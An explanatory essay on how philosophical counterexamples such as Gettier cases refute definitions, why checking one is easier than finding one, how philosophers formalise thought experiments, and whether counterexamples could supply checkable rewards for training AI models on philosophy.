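# Philosophical counterexamples: how they are checked, and whether AI can be trained on them

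## Definitions, counterexamples and the Gettier cases

In philosophy, a counterexample is a real or imagined case that shows a proposed definition or general principle to be wrong. Philosophers have used counterexamples since at least Plato's dialogues. The two most famous appear in Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which persuaded most philosophers to stop defining knowledge as justified true belief. AI developers also have a reason to be interested in counterexamples. Their models learn best from tasks with checkable answers, which are rare in philosophy, but a person or a program might be able to mark a counterexample right or wrong.

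### What a definition claims

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word. A philosophical definition, which philosophers often call an analysis, is more ambitious. It is a list of conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, for something to fall under a concept. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it. A set of conditions is sufficient if whatever meets them all falls under the concept. Michael Shaffer, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, uses the stock illustration: being an unmarried man is both necessary and sufficient for being a bachelor. With C for the concept and D for the conditions, a definition has this form:

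For every possible case x, C(x) if and only if D(x).

A definition of knowledge has to hold in every possible case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains that a definition could match every actual instance of knowledge and still fail, because someone could have known something without meeting the conditions, or met them without knowing. This is why philosophers think they can test definitions on made-up stories.

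A definition that says something falls under a concept C if and only if it meets conditions D makes two general claims, that everything that falls under C meets D and that everything that meets D falls under C. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, describes the usual attack on a general claim, in which a philosopher proposes that all Fs are Gs and a colleague comes up with a case that is intuitively an F but not a G. A case can show that a definition is too broad, by meeting D without falling under C, or too narrow, by falling under C without meeting D.

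Suppose someone defines a game as an activity with a winner and a loser. Poker and soccer fit, but the definition is too narrow because patty-cake, Shaffer's example, is a game that nobody wins. It is also too broad, because a lawsuit has a winner and a loser but is not a game. A principle such as "it is always wrong to break a promise" contains only one general claim, so the only kind of case that refutes it is a promise that someone may rightly break.

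Ludwig Wittgenstein, from whom Shaffer takes the example of games, drew the much stronger conclusion that games have no set of defining features in common, only overlapping resemblances like those within a family, and that most concepts are like this. Colin McGinn has replied that the difficulty of finding a definition does not prove that there is none. The dispute affects what we can hope to learn from counterexamples, because if Wittgenstein is right about a concept, critics can keep refuting definitions of it without ever reaching a correct one.

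### Socrates and the borrowed weapons

Early in Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus says that money is useful mainly because it lets a good man pay his debts and die with a clear conscience. Socrates asks whether justice, then, is simply telling the truth and returning what one has received. He offers a counterexample in which a man borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and demands them back. Returning the weapons would meet the definition but would not be just, and Cephalus agrees at once. Socrates then rejects the definition as too broad.

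Cephalus leaves the argument to his heir, Polemarchus, who tries a repair, meaning a change to a definition in answer to a counterexample. His new definition is that justice is giving people their due, which he takes to mean helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates objects that people misjudge one another, so a man who takes good people for his enemies would be acting justly in harming people who have done no wrong. Polemarchus repairs the definition again by saying that a friend is someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates rejects this version with a general argument, that a just man would not harm anyone at all, rather than with another case. Thrasymachus, who has been listening, then loses his temper. He complains that asking questions is easier than answering them, and tells Socrates to stop asking and say for himself what justice is.

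### Justified true belief

The standard modern example concerns knowledge, in the sense of knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. On the definition that Gettier attacked, a person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Each condition for knowledge rules out certain cases. In *Thought experiment 3*, Edmonds (2024) illustrates this with the fact that more people attended Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 than Donald Trump's in 2017. Hannah has never thought about the matter, so she has no belief about it and does not know it. Jason does not know it either, because he believes Trump's false claim to have drawn the largest audience ever. Rachel believes the truth, but only because she has a theory that presidents whose surnames begin with T are unpopular. She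 is right by luck, and the justification condition excludes cases like hers.

The justification condition requires only that a belief have adequate support, not that the believer be able to defend it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, though they could not produce a defence of that belief.

Gettier cited recent versions of this definition by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and added in a footnote that Plato seemed to be considering something similar. Popular accounts often go further and present the definition as the settled view from Plato until 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this story "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the people who spelled the definition out were mainly attacking it. Whether the counterexamples succeed does not depend on how many people had held the view.

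### Ten coins

Gettier's paper is about three pages long and begins with two assumptions, followed by the story. The first assumption is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one proposition, deduces another from it, and accepts the other as a result, that person is justified in believing the other too.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has no idea how many he is carrying.

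Smith's belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket meets every condition:

- **Truth.** Smith will get the job, and Smith has ten coins in his pocket.
- **Belief.** Smith accepts the proposition, having seen that it follows from what he thinks about Jones.
- **Justification.** Smith had strong evidence for the proposition about Jones. That proposition was false, but by Gettier's opening assumptions a false belief can be justified, and a valid deduction passes the justification on.

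The definition therefore implies that Smith knows. Gettier's verdict, his judgement on whether the concept applies in the case, is that Smith clearly does not. The belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, but Smith bases it on a count of the coins in someone else's. If the verdict is right, justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge, so the definition is too broad. The case gives no reason to doubt that all three conditions are necessary, and most philosophers who work on knowledge still think they are. Gettier's other case has the same structure, with a Ford that Jones turns out not to own and a random guess about Brown's whereabouts that turns out to be correct.

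The parts of this argument have different kinds of support. Truth and belief need no argument, because whoever writes the story can stipulate them. Justification depends on the two assumptions. Anyone who held that only true beliefs can be justified would deny that Smith was justified in his belief about Jones, and the case would fail. The verdict that Smith lacks knowledge has the least support. Gettier gives one sentence of explanation and otherwise relies on his readers to agree. Most philosophers did, although Weatherson mentions survey evidence that not everybody shares the reaction.

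Cases with this structure are much older than 1963. Around the year 770, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day who see a mirage, take it for water, and on reaching the spot find real water under a rock. They had a good reason to believe there was water there, and they were right, but only by luck. Edmonds retells another of his cases, in which an observer sees a cloud of insects above a fire that has not yet begun to smoke, takes it for smoke, and correctly concludes that something is burning. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. These are all now called Gettier cases, meaning cases in which a justified belief is true by luck and so seems not to be knowledge. An eighth-century Buddhist and a twentieth-century American both came up with such cases, which is some evidence, though from only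 two philosophers, that the verdict is not specific to one culture.

Gettier's refutation has an unusually good reputation for one in philosophy. In *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem*, Hetherington quotes David Lewis's remark that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, though Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel may have done it. But Hetherington himself thinks philosophers have never properly understood why Gettier was right, if he was, and Weatherson argues that the old definition might be worth keeping despite the verdict on Gettier's cases.

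The refutation did not supply a replacement definition. An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition, that S did not infer the belief from anything false. This rules out Smith's case, because he reasoned from a falsehood about Jones, but it does not rule out the case of James, who sits in a park looking at a robot dog so lifelike that nobody could tell it from a real one by sight. He believes that there is a dog in the field, and there is a real one a few feet away, out of his view. James formed his belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything. The belief is true and, most philosophers would say, justified, but it still does not seem to be knowledge. Many further repairs have also met counterexamples, and no definition of knowledge has won general acceptance in the sixty years since the refutation. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel described this history to Edmonds as an "arms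 race" between definitions and counterexamples.

### Training without an answer key

A language model gets its basic abilities by learning to predict text. Developers then train it further, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation training, the model learns to reproduce reference answers that the developers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise.

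*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where a program can score a model's answers. Bengio and Prunkl, in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, credit reasoning models with major advances particularly where answers are easy to verify. Most philosophical conclusions can't be checked this way, because there is no answer key for a question like what justice is. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, notes that even forecasters can practise on short-range predictions and check the results, but philosophers never get such feedback, especially in ethics. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, thinks developers will need their systems to do good philosophy anyway, because an AI that is supposed to be honest and avoid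 manipulating people will have to apply those concepts in situations no human has faced. He sees this as the same kind of work as testing "justified true belief" against a Gettier case.

Developers can try to train models without an answer key, but the substitutes have known weaknesses. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) notes that imitation training treats one reference answer as the only right one, even where many answers would do. Good philosophical essays on the same question can differ in nearly every sentence. Developers can also collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward is then only as good as the predictions, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that in fields without reliable feedback, stronger training could make models better at exploiting the flaws in such a score.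 If AI systems make the judgements instead, the research organisation Forethought sees a regress in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, because someone then has to establish that those judgements are sound.

There is some evidence against counting on training in mathematics and code to improve a model's philosophy as a side effect. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models that had gone through different kinds of reinforcement learning. Their scores on a set of mathematics problems all fell between 77.6 and 81.0, but their scores on Arena-Hard, a test made up of open-ended requests, ranged from 64.2 to 79.4. Neither test is about philosophy, but the results show that models almost equally good at checkable work can differ considerably on open-ended requests.

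Nobody can mark a new theory of knowledge against a list of correct theories, but a counterexample to one might be easier to check. People often agree on whether Smith's belief meets the three conditions, and on whether Smith knows, even when they disagree about what knowledge is. If their answers are reliable enough, a model could score 1 for a case that breaks a definition and 0 for one that does not. Part of that score would depend on a verdict about the case, which no program can look up. And a model that always succeeded in breaking definitions might still be no better than Socrates at supplying one. It remains open whether counterexamples give philosophy a part that people or programs can check and, if so, how much of philosophy that part includes.

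## Why checking a counterexample is easier than finding one or writing a definition

Most philosophers readily accepted Gettier's refutation, but they have never agreed on a replacement definition. In *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) argue that this pattern is typical. It is very hard to write a definition that no counterexample refutes, moderately hard to find a counterexample to someone else's definition, and easy to recognise a genuine counterexample when someone presents one.

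### The paradox of self-consultation

Checking a counterexample is easier than finding one or writing a definition, which is puzzling. Baumgaertner and Molyneux imagine a philosopher who reads Gettier's paper and sees at once that he is right. Years later she publishes her own definition of knowledge, and within months a colleague refutes it with a case she had never considered. She has no doubt that the counterexample is genuine. But if she knows what knowledge requires, why did she publish a wrong definition? And if she doesn't know, how can she tell that the counterexample works? Her colleague is just as puzzling, because anyone who can reliably refute other people's definitions would seem to know the right one and be able to write it down.

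Baumgaertner and Molyneux call the general problem the paradox of self-consultation. Philosophers, and to some extent mathematicians and linguists, make progress by asking themselves questions. This is puzzling because if they already know the answers, they have nothing to discover, and if they don't, it is unclear how asking themselves could help. A related puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

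### Why tacit knowledge and fast thinking do not explain it

One obvious explanation is that people can sort cases using tacit knowledge of their concepts, without explicitly knowing the rules they sort by. For example, the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Similarly, most of us can recognise a relative's face but could not draw it.

Baumgaertner and Molyneux think the tacit knowledge explanation is partly right, but that it names the ability without explaining how anyone can sort cases reliably without access to the rules. It also predicts only two levels of difficulty, one for sorting cases and one for stating rules, but finding a counterexample is harder than the first and easier than the second. They make this second objection to every other two-part explanation, such as conscious versus unconscious information, or knowing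 how to use a concept versus knowing when it applies. The objection is weaker than it looks, because someone could reply that finding a counterexample just takes repeated use of tacit knowledge, which is close to the account Baumgaertner and Molyneux end up giving.

They also argue against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between a fast, automatic, error-prone System 1 and a slow, deliberate, more reliable System 2. On that view, faster thinking is less accurate. In philosophy, the faster judgements seem to be the more accurate ones. People recognise good counterexamples quickly and apparently correctly, but they write definitions slowly and get them wrong. Adding a third, even slower system would not help, and inventing three new systems with exactly the right strengths would only rename the three levels. This argument relies on the quick judgements being accurate, because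 if many of them were wrong, they would look very much like the work of System 1.

### The concept as a black box

In the positive account, a concept is a black box that sorts cases. You give it a case and it outputs yes, no or occasionally nothing, but you can't see inside it. It might contain a rule stored out of conscious reach, or it might contain no stored rule, only connections like those in an artificial neural network. Baumgaertner and Molyneux don't need to decide between these, because their account only requires that you can use the box without knowing how it works.

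To check a proposed counterexample, you work out how the definition classifies the case, give the box the same case, and compare the answers. In the ten coins case, the definition implies that Smith knows, but the box outputs no, so the definition does not match the concept. We write w(c, t) for the work of checking case c against definition t.

To find a counterexample, you have to try cases until the definition and the box disagree. If that happens at the nth case, the work is the sum of all the checks:

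w(t) = w(1, t) + w(2, t) + … + w(n, t)

To write a definition that has no counterexamples, you have to try definitions, and for each of them you have to search through cases. If the mth definition is the one that holds up, the work is the sum of all the searches:

W = w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₘ)

Suppose checking a case takes one minute, a search for a counterexample goes through 200 cases, and a philosopher tries 50 definitions before settling on one. Then each search takes 200 minutes, and the whole project takes 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work. The tasks also differ in logical form. In the table, Falsify(c, t) means that case c is a genuine counterexample to definition t, ∃ means "there is", and ¬ means "not".

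| Task | Question to answer | Logical form | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a counterexample | Does case c refute definition t? | Falsify(c, t) | 1 minute |
| Find a counterexample | Does some case x refute t? | ∃x Falsify(x, t) | 200 minutes |
| Write a definition | Is there a definition y that no case refutes? | ∃y ¬∃x Falsify(x, y) | 10,000 minutes |

This is how Baumgaertner and Molyneux resolve the paradox. The philosopher who published a wrong definition had access to her concept of knowledge, but only one case at a time, and she had not yet considered the case her colleague found. They compare her to a scientist testing the claim that all ravens are black. Anyone can see that a white raven refutes the claim, but finding one may take years, and finding a general claim about ravens without exceptions takes longer still. On this view, philosophers in the armchair are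 performing a kind of experiment on themselves.

A clever philosopher might start with a case that nearly works and adjust it until it does. Baumgaertner and Molyneux accept that this can shorten a search enormously, but they think cleverness cannot remove the gap between the levels. Suppose there were only 1,000 possible cases. Finding a counterexample would take one check at best and 1,000 at worst. Finding a definition and establishing that it has no counterexample would take at least 1,000 checks, because even if the philosopher's first definition were right, she would still have to check every case against it.

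Philosophers can always invent new cases, so in practice nobody completes the last task. In the worked example, the fiftieth definition has survived only 200 cases, and a later section considers how strongly that supports the definition.

### The comparison with mathematical proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is over a hundred pages long, took far more work to find than to check. Baumgaertner and Molyneux find the comparison with counterexamples promising but imperfect. Checking a proof means following a series of explicit inferences, whereas recognising a counterexample feels like an instant judgement, and looking for one involves a lot of hazy intuition and trial and error.

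They reject outright the idea that checking a counterexample, finding one and writing a definition differ only as short proofs differ from long ones. Euclid's proof about the angles of a triangle takes a few lines, and Wiles did the same sort of work in more steps. If the three philosophical tasks differed only in that way, their difficulty should vary continuously instead of falling into three levels, and it would be unclear why writing definitions is the hardest.

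Another difference matters more for marking answers. A proof contains everything a reader needs to confirm that a theorem holds in every case, even when there are infinitely many, but a definition of knowledge comes with nothing like that. In the black-box model, you can check a refutation quickly, but you can confirm a definition only by searching for counterexamples and repeatedly failing to find any.

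### Whether the work has to multiply

Philosophers can sometimes cover a whole class of cases at once with a general argument, as mathematicians do when they prove things about all numbers without trying each one. Socrates refuted Polemarchus's last definition of justice by arguing that a just man harms nobody, without describing another case. So Baumgaertner and Molyneux seem to overstate the point when they say that a philosopher who cannot see inside the box has no choice but to go through cases one by one. But a general argument needs premises that people accept, and these may be no easier to establish than the definition.

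A single counterexample can also eliminate many definitions. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied an abstract version of this problem, in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set by asking questions. The learner can ask whether an item belongs to the set, which corresponds to asking for a verdict on a case, or propose a whole set and receive either a yes or a counterexample. Angluin shows that a learner who knows the right answer is one of N candidates, and proposes them one at a time, may need N − 1 proposals. The learner can do much better by proposing a composite that classifies each item as the majority of the remaining candidates do. Any counterexample to the composite is an item that the majority misclassify, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

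With 50 definitions, five counterexamples are enough, because the candidates shrink from 50 to at most 25, then 12, 6, 3 and 1. At 200 minutes per counterexample, this takes 1,000 minutes instead of nearly 10,000. But Angluin notes that keeping a list of all the remaining candidates is infeasible in most domains, and philosophers have no list that they know to contain the right definition. The method also doesn't always save work. If the unknown set contains a single string of n binary digits, like a password, and the learner may propose only sets of that kind, each wrong guess may rule out only itself, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses. The number of counterexamples needed therefore depends on how the possible definitions are related.

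Angluin's setting also suggests why a philosopher benefits from having critics. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) summarises her results on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. An algorithm can learn any regular language efficiently if it can both ask about individual strings and receive counterexamples to its guesses, but no algorithm can do so with only one of the two. Concepts like knowledge are not regular languages, so this is just an analogy, but a philosopher alone with a black box is like a learner who can only ask about individual strings. A colleague can give her counterexamples that she could not easily find by herself.

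### Whether there is a definition to find

Michael Bishop has a different explanation for why definitions are so hard to write. He thinks most of the concepts philosophers care about have no definition. In *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy*, Bishop (1992) argues that this is likely even if a definition only has to get the clear cases right. Suppose, as he thinks psychology shows, that a concept covers whatever meets any one of several descriptions. A traditional definition would have to state conditions that all of those things meet and nothing else does. The more varied the things are, the fewer conditions they share (crows have more in common with each other than birds do), and a philosophical definition is meant to cover every possible case. Bishop admits that other factors could outweigh this one. His evidence that they don't is that philosophers since Plato have not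 produced a single definition of an important concept that is widely considered successful today.

That record fits both explanations, because we should expect centuries of failure whether a correct definition takes an enormous search to find or doesn't exist. A definition of knowledge that lasted would show that Bishop was wrong about knowledge. The idea that the search is merely long is harder to refute, since the search could always turn out to be longer. In training, the difference matters more for the model that writes definitions than for the one that attacks them, because the writer might be working on a task with no solution.

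### Whether the easy judgement is correct

Baumgaertner and Molyneux say they will not explain how people can tell so quickly that a counterexample is genuine. They treat that ability as a black box and ask why the other tasks are harder. Their model therefore explains why some tasks take more effort than others, but it gives no reason to think that the verdicts are true. Someone whose black box counted every confident true belief as knowledge would also find checking easy, searching harder and defining hardest, and would confidently "refute" good definitions with cases of lucky guesses.

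There is some evidence that checking counterexamples is harder than supposed. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, produce counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "friend" and "game". Five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, then judged whether 60 of them were valid. Pairs of raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the items. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, were only 0.10 to 0.38. In one item, accusing was defined as saying that someone did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

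This does not directly contradict Baumgaertner and Molyneux, who claim only that *genuine* counterexamples are easy to recognise. On average the raters accepted 32% of the items, so most of what they saw was doubtful or bad. But a judge who marks a model's output for training does not know in advance which counterexamples are genuine, and has to reject the bad ones as well as recognise the good ones. This is evidently harder than agreeing that Gettier's counterexamples succeed.

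### Recognising good philosophy in general

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a much broader claim in *Can AI do philosophy?*, writing that people are generally better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. For example, it is easier to see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good work than to do work as good as his. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems until the systems are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

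The black-box model gives this claim little support. It shows only that it is easy to recognize when a particular case refutes a particular definition. Judging whether Parfit's theories are true is more like confirming a definition, which has no short check. Bentham's Bulldog would have the graders mark skill in reasoning instead of agreement with their own conclusions. This is more realistic, but skilled reasoning can still reach false conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the ladder could lead to either view. Judges might also lose their advantage over authors at some level of ability, though Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if the advantage stopped abruptly.

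The claim that checking is easier would be less plausible if philosophers often missed errors deliberately planted in sophisticated arguments, if they gave fluent but empty essays the same marks as good ones, or if expert judges disagreed widely. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised with funding from Forethought, may provide some evidence about how much judges disagree. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, and the judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and at least ten other philosophers. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. Separate marks from each judge would show whether they recognised the same essays as good, but we could not learn much about this from a list of winners alone.

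## What has to be true for a counterexample to succeed

Baumgaertner and Molyneux count checking a counterexample as one quick comparison between how a definition classifies a case and how the concept does. But a counterexample is a short argument, and it can fail at several points. For a case to refute a definition,

1. the case has to be possible,
2. it has to meet the definition's conditions as written (or fail one of them, if the critic says that the definition is too narrow),
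3. the verdict on whether the concept applies has to be right, and
4. the words have to keep the same meaning throughout.

A round square is not a counterexample to any definition of a square, because a round square is impossible. More often, a proposed counterexample fails because the case is possible but the definition handles it correctly, or because the verdict about the case is wrong. If people accept a counterexample that fails in any of these ways, the result is a false refutation.

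### Gettier's argument in symbols

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how these parts fit together, starting from Timothy Williamson's reconstruction of Gettier's argument. Ichikawa and Jarvis (2007), in *Thought-experiment intuitions and truth in fiction*, give a case for testing that reconstruction. Joe has left his watch at home. A clock on the wall says 10:15, so he thinks he has fifteen minutes until Mr Pumbleton expects him at 10:30. The clock is slow and it is already 10:30, but Pumbleton expects Joe at 10:45 because his secretary made a mistake. So Joe does have fifteen minutes. His belief is justified and true, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

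*Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007), a handout for a Harvard course, explains how to turn such a story into a formula. It replaces every name with a variable, and does the same with the proposition that the character believes. This leaves a relation, GC, that anyone might have to any proposition. GC(x, p) means "person x stands to proposition p as Joe does in the story", JTB(x, p) means "x has a justified true belief that p", and K(x, p) means "x knows that p". N(x, p) is short for JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p), or "x has a justified true belief that p without knowing it". The symbol □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", ∀ means "for every", and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so".

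| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Definition under attack | □∀x∀p (K(x, p) ↔ JTB(x, p)) | Necessarily, a person knows something if and only if she has a justified true belief in it. |
| Possibility premise | ◇∃x∃p GC(x, p) | Someone could be in Joe's position. |
| Counterfactual premise | ∃x∃p GC(x, p) □→ ∀x∀p (GC(x, p) → N(x, p)) | If someone were in Joe's position, anyone in it would have a justified true belief without knowledge. |
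| Conclusion | ◇∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p)) | Someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge. |

The conclusion follows from the two premises and contradicts the definition. Philosophers usually explain "if it were" sentences in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The counterfactual premise is true if, in the worlds most like ours where anyone is in Joe's position, everyone in that position has a justified true belief without knowledge. If the possibility premise is true, there are such worlds. So if both premises are true, someone in at least one possible world has a justified true belief without knowledge.

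The counterfactual premise combines two claims, that Joe's belief meets the definition's conditions and that it is not knowledge. The argument fails unless K stands for the same concept in every row of the table, and nothing in the table guarantees that it does.

The counterfactual premise looks clumsy because the obvious alternative is wrong. The handout compares the premise to the sentence "If an animal escaped from the zoo, it would be a monkey," which could be true if only the monkey house had a broken lock. But a formula that applied the conditional to each animal separately would wrongly imply that Fred, an elephant, would be a monkey if he escaped.

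### Deviant versions of a story

It would be simpler to say that anyone in Joe's position *must* have a justified true belief without knowledge:

□∀x∀p (GC(x, p) → (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p)))

Williamson points out that this is false, because a short story leaves out nearly everything, though it suits the traditional view that philosophers discover necessary truths by thinking about cases. Ichikawa and Jarvis give two ways of filling in the details that spoil the counterexample. In one, dozens of other clocks hang on the same wall, all showing different times, and Joe ignores them. His belief is then unjustified, so the definition correctly implies that he does not know. In the other, Joe knows that Pumbleton is watching him on closed-circuit television and will correctly predict that he needs fifteen minutes to reach the office, so he does know how long he has. Both versions, which philosophers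 call deviant, are consistent with every word of the original story.

A careful author could add that there are no other clocks, that Joe has no other evidence, and so on. Williamson doubts that anyone could complete the list. Ichikawa and Jarvis think someone clever might complete it, but that doing so would not rescue the strict premise, because the original story was convincing without the additions.

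The strict premise does seem to hold for some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* gives the example of people whose mental lives have always been exactly like ours, but whom an evil demon deceives about the world. If they are as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours, justified belief cannot simply be belief produced by a reliable process. This description fixes the victims' whole mental lives, so it leaves little room for a detail like Joe's extra clocks.

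### Making the refutation depend on contingent facts

Williamson's counterfactual premise is only about the closest worlds where someone is in Joe's position, so remote deviant versions of the case don't make it false. Walls of contradictory clocks are rare, so in the closest worlds that person has presumably just read a slow clock.

But suppose a real man somewhere matches every detail in the story and is also ignoring dozens of other clocks. No world is closer to ours than our own, so the premise now covers him. The premise is that *everyone* in Joe's position has a justified true belief without knowledge, so this one man makes it false. On Williamson's account, Joe's story would then fail to refute the definition.

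Ichikawa and Jarvis find this unacceptable because a professor who tells Joe's story to a class should not have to worry about whether such a man exists. They also point out that if he did exist, the students would be in a Gettier case about the definition of knowledge, since they would have deduced a true conclusion from a justified but false premise.

Malmgren (2011), in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements*, makes the same objection with an uncle named Smith, who fits a Gettier story about Fords but has good reason to think he hallucinates people driving them. Nobody who learned about this uncle would take back the original verdict. Williamson replies that they should take it back, and attributes their refusal to a common human reluctance to admit mistakes. Malmgren calls this ad hoc, because Williamson relies on people being right to dismiss deviant versions when those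 versions are remote possibilities. Her position seems stronger. A version is deviant because the storyteller did not mean it, and it remains deviant if it turns out to be real.

Turkewitz suggests that we could settle the worry by finding or staging an ordinary Gettier case in real life. A real case of justified true belief without knowledge would refute the definition by itself, so we would not need a premise about what *would* happen. It would not make Williamson's premise true, since one deviant case makes that premise false no matter how many ordinary ones there are.

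In *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Geddes defends a variant of Williamson's premise: someone in Joe's position would *normally* have a justified true belief without knowledge. A single exception, such as a man with a wall of clocks, does not make this false. The premise still seems to depend on contingent facts, which matters to philosophers who think their method needs no evidence from experience. It matters much less to someone marking counterexamples, who mainly needs to know which version of the story to judge.

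### What is true in the story

Ichikawa and Jarvis answer this by distinguishing a text from the story it tells. They have a Professor Muthos tell Joe's story to a class, and no reader supposes that the professor is a wizard, though nothing in the text rules it out. In the same way, it is true in Joe's story that he is not ignoring a wall of other clocks. Let g be the proposition that everything true in the story is true. Their argument then has two premises:

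- ◇g: the story, with everything that readers properly take to be part of it, could be true.
- □(g → ∃x∃p (JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))): necessarily, if it is true, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge.

The wall of clocks does not undermine these premises, even if a real person is standing in front of one, because g is false in any world where Joe ignores such a wall.

Readers have to work out g from the text. Williamson objects that this brings contingent facts back into the argument, because on an influential theory of fiction, what is true in a story depends partly on what the real world is like. Ichikawa and Jarvis reply that readers use their knowledge of fiction only to work out what g is. Similarly, a student needs to know English to follow a proof in English, but facts about English are not among the proof's premises.

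Readers may also imagine the same case differently. Turkewitz describes a woman running for the 8:30 bus, relying on a watch that has stopped at 8:28. The time is 8:35, but the bus is late. She hears the engine start as she comes round the corner, and she catches the bus. Depending on how a reader pictures the scene, the sound of the engine might give her separate evidence that she can still catch it. Two readers could therefore give opposite verdicts without disagreeing about what knowledge is.

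### Whether a bare possibility is enough

Malmgren's own proposal needs only one premise:

◇∃x∃p (GC(x, p) & JTB(x, p) & ¬K(x, p))

The premise is that someone could be in Joe's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. The conclusion follows directly. One ordinary version of the case is enough, so deviant versions, imaginary or real, don't matter.

Malmgren also considers a premise about all the *intended* versions of a story, but cannot say which versions these are. If they are the versions in which nothing gives Joe knowledge or undermines his justification, the premise is trivial, and we can see that it is true without a thought experiment. If the premise instead lists the facts that would spoil the case, writing it requires the kind of theory of knowledge that philosophers have failed to produce since Gettier. This makes it hard to write a rule that excludes deviant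 versions.

One objection to Malmgren's proposal is that it is too weak. Someone who judges that Joe lacks knowledge should judge the same if the story adds that he dislikes cabbage, but a bare possibility claim does not rule out that Joe has knowledge in the expanded story. Malmgren replies that the commitment to judge both cases alike comes from the reasons for the judgement. If she tells one student to take their feet off the table, she should normally say the same to the next student who does it, although her remark was only about the first.

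Geddes raises a more serious objection, about disagreement. Suppose a critic of Gettier thinks that Joe's belief is unjustified. If we read this verdict the way Malmgren reads the usual one, the critic is saying only that someone could be in Joe's position and have an unjustified belief. The wall of clocks shows that this is true, and Gettier's supporters can accept it. So on this reading the two sides don't contradict each other, although they plainly disagree about Joe.

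Using Malmgren's premise as a marking rule would also let through far too many counterexamples. Suppose a story says only that Joe looked at a clock and correctly concluded that he had fifteen minutes. Someone could fit that description and have a justified true belief without knowledge, since the clock might be slow and the secretary careless. The premise is true and the argument is sound, but the reader has had to invent the whole counterexample. Malmgren is trying to describe what people think when a case convinces them, so this is not a fault in her theory. But a judge should ask what is true in the version of the story that the text leads readers to imagine, which is close to what Ichikawa and Jarvis recommend.

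### Using one word for two concepts

A possible case with an obvious verdict still doesn't refute a definition if the critic uses a word in a different sense than the definition does. Pourghannad and Hosseini write in *The Counterexample Method and Armchair Philosophy* that the critic may be talking about a slightly different concept, Knowledge\*. Her verdict is then true but irrelevant to a definition of knowledge. The same can happen with words in the definition's conditions. For example, a critic might call a belief justified because nobody could blame a person for holding it, when the definition used "justified" to mean supported by good evidence.

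Pourghannad and Hosseini use this point to attack the whole method. They argue that a critic who has the concept being defined can compare it with the definition directly and doesn't need a case. This sets a very demanding standard for having a concept. Nobody would have the concept of knowledge unless they could correctly judge whether it is the same as justified true belief, so philosophers who accepted that definition until they read Gettier would have lacked the concept. On the black-box account, people can have a concept and use it well without being able to see what it contains, so they still need cases.

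They are more convincing about disagreement. If two people give different verdicts on a wide range of cases that they both understand, the most likely explanation may be that they have different concepts. In that case neither has to be mistaken, and someone who sees only their verdicts cannot tell whether either of them is.

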